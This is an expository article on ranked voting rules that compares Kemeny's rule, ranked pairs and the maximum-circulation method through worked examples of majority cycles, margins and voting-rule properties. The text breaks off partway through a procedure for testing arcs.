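# Maximum-circulation and flow-based voting rules compared with Kemeny and ranked pairs

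## From ballots to a graph of votes, and the properties a rule is judged by

In a ranked election, each voter lists the candidates from best to worst, and a voting rule turns these lists into a winner, several tied winners, or a ranking. With two candidates, the one more voters prefer should win. With three or more, a natural approach is to compare every pair by counting how many voters rank each candidate above the other. This can fail because one majority may prefer A to B, another B to C, and a third C to A. Whichever of the three wins, a majority would have preferred someone else.

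Many rules that start from head-to-head counts are proposals for what to do at that point. John Kemeny published one in 1959, and Nicolaus Tideman published ranked pairs in 1987. *The Strong Maximum Circulation Algorithm* (Atkinson, Ganz and colleagues, 2023) proposes another, which cancels votes that form cycles. Comparing these rules requires a way to draw an election as a graph and a list of desirable properties.

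### Fifteen ballots

Fifteen voters rank A, B and C. Six submit A > B > C, four submit B > C > A, and five submit C > A > B.

The groups of six and five voters rank A above B, and the group of four ranks B above A, so A beats B 11 to 4. The groups of six and four rank B above C, so B beats C 10 to 5. The groups of four and five rank C above A, so C beats A 9 to 6. The margin of a contest is the number of votes on one side minus the number on the other.

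| Contest | Votes for | Votes against | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 11 | 4 | 7 |
| B over C | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| C over A | 9 | 6 | 3 |

Each candidate beats one rival and loses to the other. Every ballot is a consistent ranking, and the cycle appears only in the totals. This is Condorcet's paradox, named after the marquis de Condorcet, the eighteenth-century French mathematician who discovered it. The smallest case, set out in *Resolving the Complexity of Some Fundamental Problems in Computational Social Choice* (2017), has one ballot each of A > B > C, B > C > A and C > A > B, and every majority is 2 to 1. The three candidates are then in the same position, so no rule that treats all candidates equally and all voters equally could separate them. The fifteen voters cast the same three rankings in unequal numbers, which gives a rule a basis for separating the candidates.

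Elections in which no candidate beats all the others are much more common in small online polls than in political elections. Ding, Holliday and Pacuit (2025), in *Characterizations of voting rules based on majority margins*, found 1 such case among 364 and 2 among 458 in two collections of political elections, which average tens of thousands of voters. In two collections of online polls, which average about 9 and 27 voters, they found 205 among 974 and 6,050 among 22,477. Ties must explain some of the gap, since they are common in small groups and stop a candidate from beating everybody. Their political examples include a 2007 council election in the Govan ward of Glasgow and the 2021 city council election in Ward 2 of Minneapolis.

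### Arcs, cycles and circulations

The counts can be drawn as a vote graph, in which each candidate is a point and an arrow, or arc, runs from i to j wherever some voter ranks i above j. The arc's capacity is the number of such voters. A "vote" here is one voter's preference on one pair, so each ballot over three candidates supplies three votes and the fifteen ballots supply 45. They lie on six arcs: A→B with capacity 11, B→A with 4, B→C with 10, C→B with 5, C→A with 9 and A→C with 6.

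The margin graph is sparser because opposite votes on each pair cancel. Only the majority side keeps an arc, and its capacity is the margin: A→B has 7, B→C has 5, and C→A has 3.

A path is a sequence of connected arcs, such as A→B→C, and a cycle is a path that returns to its starting point. The vote graph has short cycles such as A→B→A, which comes from two voters who disagree about A and B, as well as longer ones such as A→B→C→A. The only cycle in the margin graph is A→B→C→A. A cycle in the margin graph is called a majority cycle because each of its arcs represents a majority preference.

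A circulation assigns an amount to each arc, within its capacity, so that every candidate receives as much as it sends. If $q_{ij}$ is the capacity of the arc from i to j and $x_{ij}$ the amount on it, the conditions are

$$0 \le x_{ij} \le q_{ij} \quad\text{for every arc}, \qquad \sum_j x_{ij} = \sum_j x_{ji} \quad\text{for every candidate } i.$$

For instance, sending 5 votes around A→B→C→A in the vote graph and 2 more around A→C→A gives a circulation. The arcs A→B and B→C carry 5 each, C→A carries 7 and A→C carries 2. A and C each send and receive 7, and B sends and receives 5. Putting 5 votes on A→B and none elsewhere is not a circulation, because A would send 5 and receive none. Every circulation is a sum of flows around cycles, as in the first example.

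The balance condition means that each candidate has as many votes for as against. Suppose we take one vote from each of the arcs A→B, B→C and C→A. The first counts for A and against B, the second for B and against C, and the third for C and against A, so each candidate gets one vote for and one against. Removing these three votes takes equal support and opposition from every candidate, which is why Atkinson and colleagues regard a cycle of votes as a collective tie.

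The whole example shows this. A has 11 + 6 = 17 votes for it and 4 + 9 = 13 against, a balance of +4. B and C each have 14 for and 16 against, a balance of −2. Removing the circulation of the last example leaves A with 10 for and 6 against, B with 9 and 11, and C with 7 and 9, so the balances are still +4, −2 and −2. Removing any other circulation would not change them either. The number of votes for a candidate is also its Borda count, which gives a candidate one point for each rival ranked below it on each ballot. Condorcet's contemporary Jean-Charles de Borda proposed electing the candidate with the highest count, here A with 17.

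A graph without cycles gives an order of the candidates, in which i is above j whenever a path leads from i to j. If we remove the arc C→A from the margin graph, the path A→B→C remains, so A is above B and B is above C. A is also above C, although no arc joins them any longer. If we also remove B→C, A is still above B, but C is unrelated to either. An order that can leave pairs unrelated is called a partial order. A candidate with nobody above it is undominated, so A and C are both undominated in this last order.

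### From margins back to ballots

Adding up ballots by hand gets tedious with four or more candidates, and many rules need only the margins. It would be convenient to start an example with the margins and assume that some set of ballots produces them.

If n voters each rank all the candidates, the two sides of every contest add up to n, so the margins are all odd when n is odd and all even when n is even (a tie is a margin of 0, hence even). Bernard Debord proved in 1987 that this is the only restriction, so any margins that share a parity come from some set of complete rankings. *Weighted tournament solutions* (Fischer, Hudry and Niedermeier, 2016) also gives shared parity as the necessary and sufficient condition.

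The proof constructs the ballots in pairs. For example, A > B > C and C > A > B agree only that A is above B, so together they add 2 to A's margin over B and leave the other margins unchanged. With more candidates, one ballot ranks A first, B second, and then the rest, while the other ranks the rest in the opposite order, followed by A and then B. Enough such pairs produce any even margins. For odd margins, *Impossibility theorems involving weakenings of expansion consistency and resoluteness in voting* (2022) describes setting one ballot aside, subtracting its margins from the target, building the even remainder from pairs, and adding the ballot back.

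For the margins 7, 5 and 3, the construction starts with one ballot A > B > C, which gives a margin of 1 to A over B, B over C and A over C. The remaining margins are 6 for A over B, 4 for B over C, and 4 for C over A, because C must also make up the point that the first ballot gave to A. That takes three pairs of ballots for the first margin and two pairs for each of the others. The resulting fifteen ballots are six of A > B > C, four of B > C > A and five of C > A > B, which is the original electorate.

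An ordering of the pairwise contests by strength is enough to construct ballots that produce it. *Stable Voting and the Splitting of Cycles* (2025) assigns margins of 0 to the ties and 2, 4, 6 and so on to the majorities from weakest to strongest, then uses Debord's theorem to obtain ballots with those margins.

Different sets of ballots can produce the same margins, however. If one A > B > C voter and one C > B > A voter join the fifteen, every margin stays the same, but every arc of the vote graph gains a vote. A rule that uses only margins must still give the same result, while a rule that works on the vote graph may give a different one. An example for the second kind of rule therefore has to start from the ballots, or at least from the full counts for each pair.

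### Properties of a rule

A Condorcet winner is a candidate who beats every other candidate head to head. The fifteen ballots have none, but A would become one if two of the C > A > B voters changed to A > C > B, because A would then beat C by 8 to 7 and still beat B by 11 to 4. The Condorcet criterion requires a rule to elect the Condorcet winner, and nobody else, whenever one exists. Borda's proposal fails it. When three voters rank A > B > C and two rank B > C > A, A beats both rivals 3 to 2, but B wins the Borda count 7 to 6.

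When there is no Condorcet winner, the natural replacement is the Smith set, the smallest group of candidates who each beat everyone outside the group. If there is a Condorcet winner, that candidate is the whole Smith set. If we add to the three-way cycle a candidate D who loses to each of the others, the Smith set is A, B and C. A rule that seems sensible can still elect someone outside the set. Suppose the margins in the cycle are 5 each and D loses every contest by 1. A rule that elects the candidate whose worst defeat is smallest would choose D.

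Clones are candidates who stand next to each other, in some order, on every ballot. Independence of clones means that adding or removing clones never moves victory into or out of the clone group, nor changes which other candidates win. It leaves open which of the clones wins. Berker, Casacuberta and colleagues (2025), in *From Independence of Clones to Composition Consistency*, use an electorate of twelve in which A₁ and A₂ are clones:

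| Voters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 3 | A₁ > A₂ > B > C |
| 2 | A₂ > A₁ > B > C |
| 4 | B > C > A₂ > A₁ |
| 3 | C > A₂ > A₁ > B |

If the candidate with the most first places wins, B wins with 4. Without A₂, the same voters give A₁ five first places and A₁ wins. Instant runoff, which repeatedly deletes the candidate with the fewest first places and passes those ballots on to their next choice, elects A₁ in both cases. A real example is the 1934 election for governor of Oregon. Peter Zimmerman, who had narrowly lost the Republican primary, ran as an independent and took 95,519 votes, the Republican Joe Dunne took 86,923, and the Democrat Charles Martin won with 116,677. Oregon's voters did not submit rankings, so we can't know whether the two Republicans were clones in the strict sense, but surely some voters would have ranked Martin between them.

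A rule is monotonic if a winner still wins after moving up on some ballots while the other candidates keep their order among themselves. Instant runoff is not monotonic. If two B > A > C voters join the fifteen, A and B have 6 first places each and C has 5, so C drops out, its ballots pass to A, and A wins 11 to 6. If those two voters instead vote A > B > C, A has 8 first places, B has 4 and C has 5. B then drops out, its four ballots pass to C, and C beats A by 9 to 8, even though the only change is that two voters moved A up.

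Reinforcement requires that if two separate electorates have a winner in common, the merged electorate elects exactly the winners they share. Borda's rule has this property because its scores add across electorates. But reinforcement conflicts with the Condorcet criterion, as an example with nine ballots shows. One district has two ballots each of A > B > C, B > C > A and C > A > B, so all three candidates tie for the win. Another has two ballots of B > A > C and one of A > B > C, so B wins by beating A 2 to 1 and C 3 to 0. B is the only shared winner, so reinforcement requires electing B alone. But in the merged electorate A beats both B and C by 5 to 4, so the Condorcet criterion requires electing A. This conflict affects rules that choose winners; a rule that outputs a ranking can satisfy both properties if reinforcement applies to whole rankings instead.

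Reversal symmetry, the most modest of these properties, requires that a candidate who is the sole winner not win again when every voter's ballot is reversed. Electing the candidate with the most first places violates it. Suppose three voters rank A > B > C, two rank B > C > A and two rank C > B > A, so that A wins with three first places. If every ballot is reversed, A has four of the seven first places and wins again.

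The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that, with three or more candidates, no rule can do all of the following: turn every possible set of ballots into a ranking, place X above Y whenever all voters do, let the order of X and Y depend only on how voters rank those two, and avoid making one voter a dictator. Majority cycles make the third condition, called independence of irrelevant alternatives, the hardest to satisfy.

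Condorcet's three ballots show why. A beats B by 2 to 1. If we move C to the bottom of every ballot, the ballots become A > B > C, B > A > C and A > B > C. Each voter still ranks A and B as before, and now A should clearly finish above B. Independence would then put A above B in the original cycle as well, and by the same reasoning B above C and C above A. Ding, Holliday and Pacuit (2022), in *An Axiomatic Characterization of Split Cycle*, use a pair of elections of this kind to argue that requiring independence is mistaken, because a cycle can be a reason to withhold a judgment that would be sound without it.

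### Which votes to set aside

A rule that produces an order from a majority cycle must override at least one majority, and which one it overrides decides the election. In the fifteen-ballot example, overriding C's majority over A gives A→B→C, overriding B's majority over C gives C→A→B, and overriding A's majority over B gives B→C→A. Kemeny's rule chooses the order that overrides the fewest votes in total. Ranked pairs goes through the majorities from strongest to weakest and overrides one only when it would close a cycle with those already kept. The circulation rules remove votes in balanced amounts around cycles, and they remove as many as they can, a goal that Atkinson and colleagues describe as apparently the reverse of Kemeny's. They can work on the vote graph, where opposite votes on a pair form a cycle like any other, or on the margin graph, where those votes have already cancelled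 out.

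## Ranking by Kemeny's rule and by ranked pairs

A ranking of the candidates overrides a majority when it places the loser of a head-to-head contest above the winner. Kemeny's rule and ranked pairs both use the margins to rank all the candidates, then elect the one at the top. They usually give the same result. When they don't, it is because Kemeny's rule lets several small majorities together outweigh a large one and ranked pairs does not.

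### Kemeny's rule

Kemeny's rule has three steps:

1. List every possible order of the candidates.
2. For each order, add up the margins of the majorities it overrides.
3. Choose the order with the smallest total.

The fifteen-ballot election, where the margins were 7, 5 and 3, has six possible orders:

| Order | Majorities it overrides | Total margin | Total swaps from the ballots |
|---|---|---|---|
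| A > B > C | C over A | 3 | 18 |
| C > A > B | B over C | 5 | 20 |
| B > C > A | A over B | 7 | 22 |
| A > C > B | C over A, B over C | 8 | 23 |
| B > A > C | A over B, C over A | 10 | 25 |
| C > B > A | A over B, B over C | 12 | 27 |

A > B > C has the smallest total, so A wins.

The last column follows Kemeny's own approach. As Young and Levenglick (1977) explain in *A Consistent Extension of Condorcet's Election Principle*, he wanted to find a consensus among a group of experts, so he defined a distance between any two rankings. This distance is the number of pairs of candidates that the two rankings order differently, which is also the number of swaps of neighbouring candidates needed to turn one ranking into the other. C > A > B is two swaps from A > B > C, because C has to move past A and then past B. B > C > A is also two swaps away. The total distance from A > B > C to the fifteen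 ballots is therefore 6 × 0 + 4 × 2 + 5 × 2 = 18.

The two totals always choose the same order. Placing A above B creates one disagreement for each of the 4 voters who prefer B, and placing B above A creates 11. The difference is the margin, 7. So every order pays at least the minority side of each contest, here 4 + 5 + 6 = 15, and pays the margin on top for each majority it overrides. With $q_{yx}$ as the number of voters who rank y above x,

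$$\sum_{x \text{ above } y} q_{yx} \;=\; \sum_{\text{pairs}} \min(q_{xy}, q_{yx}) \;+\; \sum_{\text{overridden majorities}} \text{margin}.$$

The middle sum is the same for every order, so the last two columns of the table differ by 15 in each row.

There is also a statistical argument for adding up disagreements, which Fischer, Hudry and Niedermeier credit to Peyton Young. Suppose that one order is correct and each ballot is a noisy attempt at it. In a simple version, the probability of a ballot is proportional to $\varphi^d$, where d is its swap distance from the correct order and φ is a number below 1. The probability of all the ballots is then proportional to φ raised to the total distance, so Kemeny's order makes the ballots most likely. If φ is one half, the fifteen ballots are four times as likely when A > B > C is correct as when C > A > B is, because the total distances are 18 and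 20.

This argument is a better justification for the order than for the choice of winner. The candidate most likely to be the best is not always at the top of the most likely order, and Borda's rule may give a better estimate of the best candidate. The argument also assumes that a correct order exists, which is plausible for experts judging a question of fact but much less so for voters who want different things.

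### Ranked pairs

Ranked pairs starts from the contests, and the order emerges at the end:

1. List the majorities from the largest margin to the smallest.
2. Go down the list and lock each majority, unless it would close a cycle with majorities already locked. Skip it in that case.
3. Read the order off the locked majorities.

In the fifteen-ballot election, ranked pairs locks A over B (7) first and B over C (5) second. It skips C over A (3), which would close the cycle A→B→C→A. The order is again A > B > C. If there are no ties, the locked majorities always determine the order of every pair, because the rule skips a majority for X over Y only when a locked path already leads from Y to X. The two largest majorities are always locked, since a majority cycle needs at least three.

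Tideman (1987), in *Independence of Clones as a Criterion for Voting Rules*, describes this procedure as a process of elimination. We start with all possible orders, then strike out those that contradict the largest majority, then those that contradict the next, and so on. A majority that contradicts every remaining order is ignored. With the fifteen ballots, A over B leaves A > B > C, A > C > B and C > A > B. B over C then leaves only A > B > C, so C over A is ignored.

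A reader can check a finished order without rerunning the procedure. *Complete Independence of Clones in the Ranked Pairs Rule* (Zavist and Tideman, 1989) proves that an order comes from ranked pairs exactly when, for every x ranked above y, a chain of candidates leads down the order from x to y and each candidate in it beats the next by at least as much as y beats x. If x beats y, the direct step is enough. For example, the order A > B > C overrides only C's majority of 3 over A, and it passes the test because A beats B by 7 and B beats C by 5. Supporters of an overridden majority can therefore always be shown a chain of majorities, each at least as strong, that points the other way.

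### Four candidates

In *Ranked Pairs Minimizes the p-Norm as p → ∞*, Aazami and Bray (2025) illustrate ranked pairs with a four-candidate election. The margins are all odd, so by Debord's theorem some set of ballots produces them.

| Majority | Margin | Ranked pairs |
|---|---|---|
| A over C | 11 | lock |
| C over D | 9 | lock |
| D over A | 7 | skip, because A→C→D is locked |
| B over C | 5 | lock |
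| B over D | 3 | lock |
| A over B | 1 | lock |

Locking the first two majorities fixes A > C > D and leaves B's position open. B over C then puts B above both C and D, so B over D adds nothing, and A over B puts B below A. The final order is A > B > C > D. A over B has the smallest margin in the election, but it decides the winner, since B would have finished first if that contest had gone the other way.

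Kemeny's rule gives the same order, A > B > C > D. A, C and D form a cycle with margins of 11, 9 and 7, so every order must override at least one of those three majorities and has a total of at least 7. A > B > C > D overrides only the majority for D over A, so its total is exactly 7. No other order has a total of 7, because it would also have to override only that majority, and keeping the other five gives A > B > C > D.

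### Where the two rules part

In both elections so far, one weak majority was responsible for the whole problem. Fischer, Hudry and Niedermeier give sixteen ballots over five candidates where this is not so. Relabelled in capitals, the majorities are:

- D beats A by 6.
- A beats C by 6, E by 6 and B by 2.
- C beats D by 4, and E beats D by 4.

All the other contests are ties. There are two cycles, A→C→D→A and A→E→D→A, and both include D's majority over A. An order can break both cycles by overriding that majority, for a total of 6, or by overriding C over D and E over D, for a total of 8. Kemeny's rule picks the smaller total and elects A. Ranked pairs locks the three majorities of 6, which don't form a cycle, and skips both majorities of 4 because each would complete one, so D wins.

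Both results are open to objection. Kemeny's rule overrides the majority that prefers D to A in favour of a chain containing a link of only 4. Ranked pairs overrides more total margin than it needs to, and the excess has no limit. With ten candidates in the position of C and E, it would override majorities totalling 40 to preserve one of 6. Kemeny's rule avoids this, but its result can depend on the number of such candidates. C and E are clones in this election, and without E Kemeny's rule would elect D.

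### A family with an exponent

Aazami and Bray put both rules into a single family. Choose a positive number p, raise the margin of each overridden majority to the power p, and add up the results:

$$C_p(\text{order}) \;=\; \sum_{\text{overridden majorities}} (\text{margin})^p.$$

The p-ordering is the order with the smallest $C_p$. The "p-norm" in the paper's title is the p-th root of the sum $C_p$, and taking the root doesn't change which order has the smallest value.

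When p = 1, the sum is the total margin, so the p-ordering is Kemeny's order. As p approaches 0, every positive margin raised to the power p approaches 1, so the sum approaches the number of overridden majorities. The limit is Slater's rule, which chooses an order that overrides as few majorities as possible, regardless of their size. Raising p above 1 gives large margins more weight relative to small ones, so the rule increasingly avoids overriding them. In the five-candidate election, the winner depends on whether $6^p$ or $4^p + 4^p$ is larger. They are equal when $1.5^p = 2$, at p ≈ 1.71. Below that value A wins, as under Kemeny's rule, and above it D wins, as under ranked pairs.

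Slater's rule can also disagree with the other two. In another election from the same paper, A beats B by 11, C beats D by 9, B beats D by 7, B beats C by 5, D beats A by 3 and C beats A by 1. Every cycle includes A's majority over B, so Slater's rule overrides only that majority and elects B with the order B > C > D > A. Kemeny's rule elects A with the order A > B > C > D, which overrides D over A and C over A, because those majorities total 4, less than 11. Ranked pairs also elects A. If each overridden majority is raised to the power $p$ before summing, the winner changes from B to A where $11^p = 3^p + 1$, at $p ≈ 0.39$. It seems hard to defend overriding the largest majority in the election to keep the two smallest, which is a reason to prefer either of the other rules to Slater's.

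For any given election, the winning order changes at only finitely many values of p. With three candidates and distinct margins it never changes, because each of the three orders that run along the cycle overrides one majority, and the one that overrides the weakest has the smallest sum for every positive p. Slater's rule, however, gives a three-way tie in the fifteen-ballot election. For small p, $m^p$ is approximately $1 + p \ln m$, so the p-ordering is always a Slater order, and when there are several, it is the one whose overridden margins have the smallest product.

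If all the margins are equal, as when three voters split 2 to 1 on every pair, the exponent makes no difference, because each order's sum is the number of majorities it overrides times the same constant. *The Complexity of Kemeny Aggregation with Three Rankings* (2026) states for p = 1 that Kemeny's best orders are then exactly the Slater orders.

### Why large exponents give ranked pairs

The main theorem is that if the margins are all nonzero and all different, there is a number p\* such that the p-ordering is the ranked pairs order for every p ≥ p\*. The proof depends on making each margin outweigh all the smaller ones combined.

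Take the margins 11, 9, 7, 5, 3 and 1. At p = 1 this fails immediately, as 11 is less than 9 + 7. At p = 3 it holds throughout:

- 11³ = 1331, and the smaller cubes add up to 1225.
- 9³ = 729, against 496.
- 7³ = 343, against 153.
- 5³ = 125, against 28.
- 3³ = 27, against 1.

It goes on holding for larger p, because the ratio of a smaller margin to a larger one shrinks when we raise it to a higher power. In general, n candidates have n(n − 1)/2 contests, so a margin m has fewer than n(n − 1)/2 margins below it, and each of those is at most m − 1. Aazami and Bray conclude that m outweighs them all when

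$$p > \frac{\ln\!\big(n(n-1)/2\big)}{\ln\!\big(m/(m-1)\big)}.$$

There are only finitely many margins, so the largest of these bounds works for the whole election.

At such a p, any two different orders can be compared by the largest majority, of size $m$, that one keeps and the other overrides. Both orders treat all larger majorities alike, so those add the same penalty to each. Overriding this majority adds $m^p$ to one order's penalty. The remaining contests can add at most the sum of all the smaller powers to the other's, which is less, so the order that keeps the majority has the lower total penalty. The best order must therefore keep the largest majority, then the second largest, then the third if it is compatible with the first two, and so on down the list, which is the ranked pairs procedure.

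The argument requires the margins to be distinct and nonzero. If two margins are equal, neither outweighs the other at any p, and a margin of zero has no direction to keep or override. Distinctness is the more restrictive condition in small electorates, where equal margins are common.

The value of p\* depends on the election, so no fixed p makes the p-ordering match ranked pairs in every election. Suppose D beats A by 1002, C beats D by 1000 and E beats D by 998, while A beats C by 1004 and E by 1006, and C beats E by 2. Ranked pairs elects D. Its order overrides the majorities for C and E over D, and the sum $1000^p + 998^p$ falls below $1002^p$ only when p exceeds about 240. At p = 100, the p-ordering still elects A. We can make this threshold as high as we like by bringing the ratios of the three margins closer to 1.

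Even without any exponent, the ranked pairs order still minimizes the largest majority it overrides, though other orders can tie with it. With the four-candidate margins from earlier, the largest majority that B > A > C > D overrides is also D over A, by 7, but it overrides A over B as well. In Tideman's description, ranked pairs breaks such ties by comparing the second-largest overridden majorities, and so on.

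### Why powers and not some other function

We could apply some other function f, such as a logarithm or an exponential, to each overridden margin and again choose the order with the smallest sum. Aazami and Bray prove that the only continuous functions meeting the following three requirements are $f(x) = c|x|^p$ with c ≥ 0 and p ≥ 0.

1. Scaling: for each a > 0 there is a positive constant $b_a$ with $f(ax) = b_a f(x)$ for all x. Copying every ballot ten times then leaves the comparison between orders unchanged.
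2. Size: f never decreases as a positive margin grows.
3. Sign: f is never negative and depends only on the size of the margin, so f(−x) = f(x).

Setting x = 1 in the scaling requirement gives $f(a) = b_a f(1)$. If f(1) is zero, f is zero everywhere. Otherwise g(x) = f(x)/f(1) satisfies g(ax) = g(a)g(x), and the only continuous positive functions on the positive numbers with this property are power functions. The size requirement rules out negative powers, and the sign requirement extends the result to negative margins.

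Without scaling, copying every ballot the same number of times can change the winner. Suppose the penalty for overriding a margin of x in the five-candidate election is x + x²/10. Overriding D over A has a penalty of 6 + 3.6 = 9.6, while overriding both C over D and E over D has a total penalty of 2 × (4 + 1.6) = 11.2, so A wins. If we copy every ballot ten times, the margins become 60 and 40 and the penalties become 420 and 400, so D wins even though the distribution of voters' opinions is the same.

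This is a good argument for powers over other functions, but it assumes that an order's penalty is a sum with one term per contest. It also doesn't determine which power to use. The choice between Kemeny's rule and ranked pairs still depends on whether several smaller majorities should be able to outweigh a larger one.

### Swapping neighbours

Every rule in the family elects the Condorcet winner when there is one. Suppose that A beats B and that an order places B immediately above A. If we swap them, every other pair stays in the same order. The new order no longer overrides A's majority over B, so the sum falls by the pth power of A's margin, and the original order was not the best one. In a p-ordering, therefore, no candidate stands directly below one they beat. A Condorcet winner beats every other candidate, so they must come first.

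Young and Levenglick build the same condition into their definition of a Condorcet rule for rankings: if i beats j, no chosen ranking may place j directly above i. It can save a lot of work by hand. With the four-candidate margins from earlier, only five of the 24 orders satisfy it:

| Order | Margins it overrides | Total |
|---|---|---|
| A > B > C > D | 7 | 7 |
| B > D > A > C | 1, 9 | 10 |
| B > C > D > A | 1, 11 | 12 |
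| D > A > B > C | 3, 9 | 12 |
| C > D > A > B | 3, 5, 11 | 19 |

The argument applies only to candidates who are adjacent in the ranking. D beats A by 7 in this election, but swapping them in A > B > C > D gives D > B > C > A, which overrides four majorities whose margins total 24.

The same swap shows that the whole Smith set comes first. Suppose a p-ordering places some outsider above some member of the Smith set. Then somewhere from that outsider down to that member, an outsider stands directly above a member. Every member beats every outsider, so swapping these two would lower the sum, and the order could not have been the best one. If the Smith set consists of one candidate, that candidate is the Condorcet winner, who therefore comes first.

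Since the contests between members and outsiders are now settled, the p-ordering is the best order of the Smith set followed by the best order of everyone else. This corrects the rule described earlier, which elects the candidate with the smallest worst defeat and so chose D, who lost every contest by 1. Moving D to the top would add 3 to the total penalty, and the cycle among A, B and C would still have to be broken.

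For ranked pairs, the result follows from the theorem when the margins are distinct, but a direct argument also covers ties. Locking a majority for a Smith set member over an outsider could close a cycle only if a locked path already led from that outsider back to the member. Some outsider on that path would have to beat a member, and no outsider does. Ranked pairs therefore always locks such a majority.

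The choice of exponent can therefore change the winner only when there is no Condorcet winner. When there are many voters and all the candidates are equally popular, Aazami and Bray put the chance that one exists at about 91% with three candidates, 82% with four, 75% with five, 51% with ten and 32% with twenty. The exponent doesn't matter with three candidates. Under these assumptions, it could affect the winner in at most about 18% of elections with four candidates and 68% of those with twenty.

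## Cancelling cycles with a maximum circulation

Kemeny's rule and ranked pairs both break a cycle by overriding one of its majorities, which disadvantages the candidate who won that contest. The method of Atkinson and colleagues, published in the *INFORMS Journal on Optimization* in 2025, removes votes only in closed cycles. The remaining votes determine the order.

### Why a cycle counts as a tie

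Atkinson and colleagues treat a cycle of votes as a tie because each candidate in it has one win and one loss. Kemeny's rule has to discard one of the votes instead. With one vote each for A over B, B over C and C over A, discarding the vote for C over A gives the order A, B, C, while discarding the vote for A over B gives B, C, A. A cycle of n votes on n candidates has n equally good Kemeny orders, and each candidate comes first in one and last in another. Cancelling the whole cycle leaves the candidates unranked relative to each other, which seems a fairer description of the evidence.

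This argument covers a single cycle, but the same vote can belong to several cycles, so cancelling one may use up votes in another. This happens in the fifteen-ballot election, where A beat B 11 to 4, B beat C 10 to 5 and C beat A 9 to 6. The table shows three ways to cancel cycles in the election's vote graph until none remains. Each entry is the number of times a cycle is cancelled.

| Cycle | Ends in A > B > C | Ends in A > C > B | Largest total |
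|---|---|---|---|
| A→B→A | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| B→C→B | 5 | 3 | 5 |
| C→A→C | 6 | 2 | 4 |
| A→B→C→A | 3 | 7 | 5 |
| Votes removed | 39 | 39 | 41 |
| Votes remaining | A→B 4, B→C 2 | A→C 4, C→B 2 | A→B 2, A→C 2 |

Two of these remove 39 votes each but give different results for B and C. Preferring the circulation that removes the fewest votes wouldn't decide between them, since 39 is the smallest number that leaves no cycle in this election.

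### Removing as many votes as possible

Atkinson and colleagues instead choose a circulation that removes the most votes. Writing $x_{ij}$ for the number of votes to remove from the arc from i to j, the problem is

$$\max \sum_{(i,j)} x_{ij} \quad\text{over all circulations } x.$$

A solution is a maximum circulation.

The votes left after removing a maximum circulation can't contain a cycle. Suppose votes remained on all k arcs of some cycle, and let δ be the smallest amount left on any of them. Adding δ to the circulation on each of these arcs would keep every arc within its capacity and keep flow in equal to flow out at every candidate. It would also raise the circulation's total by kδ, so the circulation would not have been a maximum.

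This proof uses only the fact that no further cycle can be added to the circulation, so it also covers the two circulations that remove 39 votes. A remainder without cycles is therefore easy to get. The reason to maximize the total is that all maximum circulations agree with one another, as proved below.

For small elections it is easier to work from the votes that remain, because removing a circulation doesn't change the candidates' balances, which here are +4 for A and −2 each for B and C. At least four votes for A must remain, so a circulation can remove at most 41 of the 45 votes. The last column of the table reaches this limit. If only four votes remain, they must all be for A, two against B and two against C, so there is only one maximum circulation. It puts A above both B and C and leaves B and C unrelated.

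### When there are several maximum circulations

Many elections have more than one maximum circulation. Atkinson and colleagues give an example with four candidates and five votes, one on each of the arcs 1→2, 2→3, 3→1, 1→4 and 4→3. The method doesn't require voters to rank every candidate, and in this example nobody has compared 2 with 4.

The graph has two cycles, 1→2→3→1 and 1→4→3→1, and both include the single vote for 3 over 1. A circulation can therefore cancel only one of them in full, and the largest possible total is 3.

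- Cancelling 1→2→3→1 leaves 1→4 and 4→3. Then 1 is above 4, 4 is above 3, and 2 is unrelated to everyone.
- Cancelling 1→4→3→1 leaves 1→2 and 2→3. Then 1 is above 2, 2 is above 3, and 4 is unrelated to everyone.

Swapping the names of candidates 2 and 4 doesn't change the graph, but cancelling one circulation leaves 2 undominated and cancelling the other leaves 4 undominated. Choosing either circulation would therefore favour one of them arbitrarily.

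The solution is to average the two by sending half a vote round each cycle. This uses up the vote for 3 over 1 and takes half a vote from each of the other four arcs, so the total is again 3. Half a vote remains on each of 1→2, 2→3, 1→4 and 4→3, so candidate 1 is now above 2 and 4, and both are above 3.

To avoid half votes, we can double every arc and cancel each cycle once, which gives the same order and leaves one whole vote on each of the four arcs. Complete ballots can also produce the doubled margins, because they are all even (0 for the tie between 2 and 4, and 2 for every other pair).

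Candidate 1 finishes above candidate 3, although the only vote comparing them directly favors 3. That vote belongs to every cycle, so every maximum circulation removes it, and the paths through 2 and through 4 then lead from 1 down to 3. Like Kemeny's rule and ranked pairs, the circulation method can reverse a direct comparison.

### The strong maximum circulation

A strong maximum circulation is a maximum circulation whose removal leaves votes on as many arcs as possible. In the five-arc example, the average is strong because removing it leaves votes on four arcs, while removing any one whole-vote circulation leaves votes on only two.

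The main theorem about the method is that all strong maximum circulations leave votes on the same arcs. The proof uses the fact that an average of maximum circulations is also a maximum circulation, since averaging preserves the capacity limits, the balance at each candidate and the total.

Atkinson and colleagues call an arc strong if at least one maximum circulation leaves votes on it. The proof then has five steps.

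1. For each strong arc, choose a maximum circulation that leaves votes on it, and average all the chosen circulations. None of them takes more than an arc's capacity, so if one leaves votes on an arc, the average does too. The average therefore leaves votes on every strong arc.
2. By definition, no maximum circulation leaves votes on any other arc. The average therefore leaves votes on exactly the strong arcs, and no maximum circulation leaves votes on more arcs than that. So the average is a strong maximum circulation.
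3. Any other strong maximum circulation leaves votes on the same number of arcs, and all of them are strong arcs. It must therefore leave votes on every strong arc, and on no others.
4. The average is a maximum circulation, so its remainder has no cycle. That remainder consists of the strong arcs, so the strong arcs form no cycle.
5. Suppose that one maximum circulation put i above j and another put j above i. One remainder would contain a path from i to j, and the other a path from j to i. Every arc on both paths is strong, so together the paths would give a cycle of strong arcs, which contradicts step 4.

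Step 5 is the reason to prefer a maximum circulation to the smaller ones that gave conflicting results for B and C. Two maximum circulations can settle different numbers of pairs, but they never order a pair in opposite ways. The strong arcs determine an order called the strong partial order.

If every candidate has as many votes for it as against it, the whole graph is a circulation, so the maximum circulation removes every vote and all the candidates tie, as in Condorcet's three-ballot example. If any candidate's votes don't balance, some votes remain. So with complete ballots, no votes remain exactly when all the Borda counts are equal.

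The set of remaining arcs is unique, but the amounts on them can vary. In the five-arc example, we could send a third of a vote round 1→2→3→1 and two thirds round 1→4→3→1. Two thirds of a vote would then remain on 1→2 and one third on 1→4, even though 2 and 4 are in identical positions. The amounts therefore don't measure how strongly the electorate prefers one candidate to another.

### Testing one arc at a time

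The proof starts from circulations that leave votes on particular arcs without explaining how to find them. Atkinson and colleagues give a procedure that tests each arc separately:

1. Find the largest total, z\*, that a circulation can remove.
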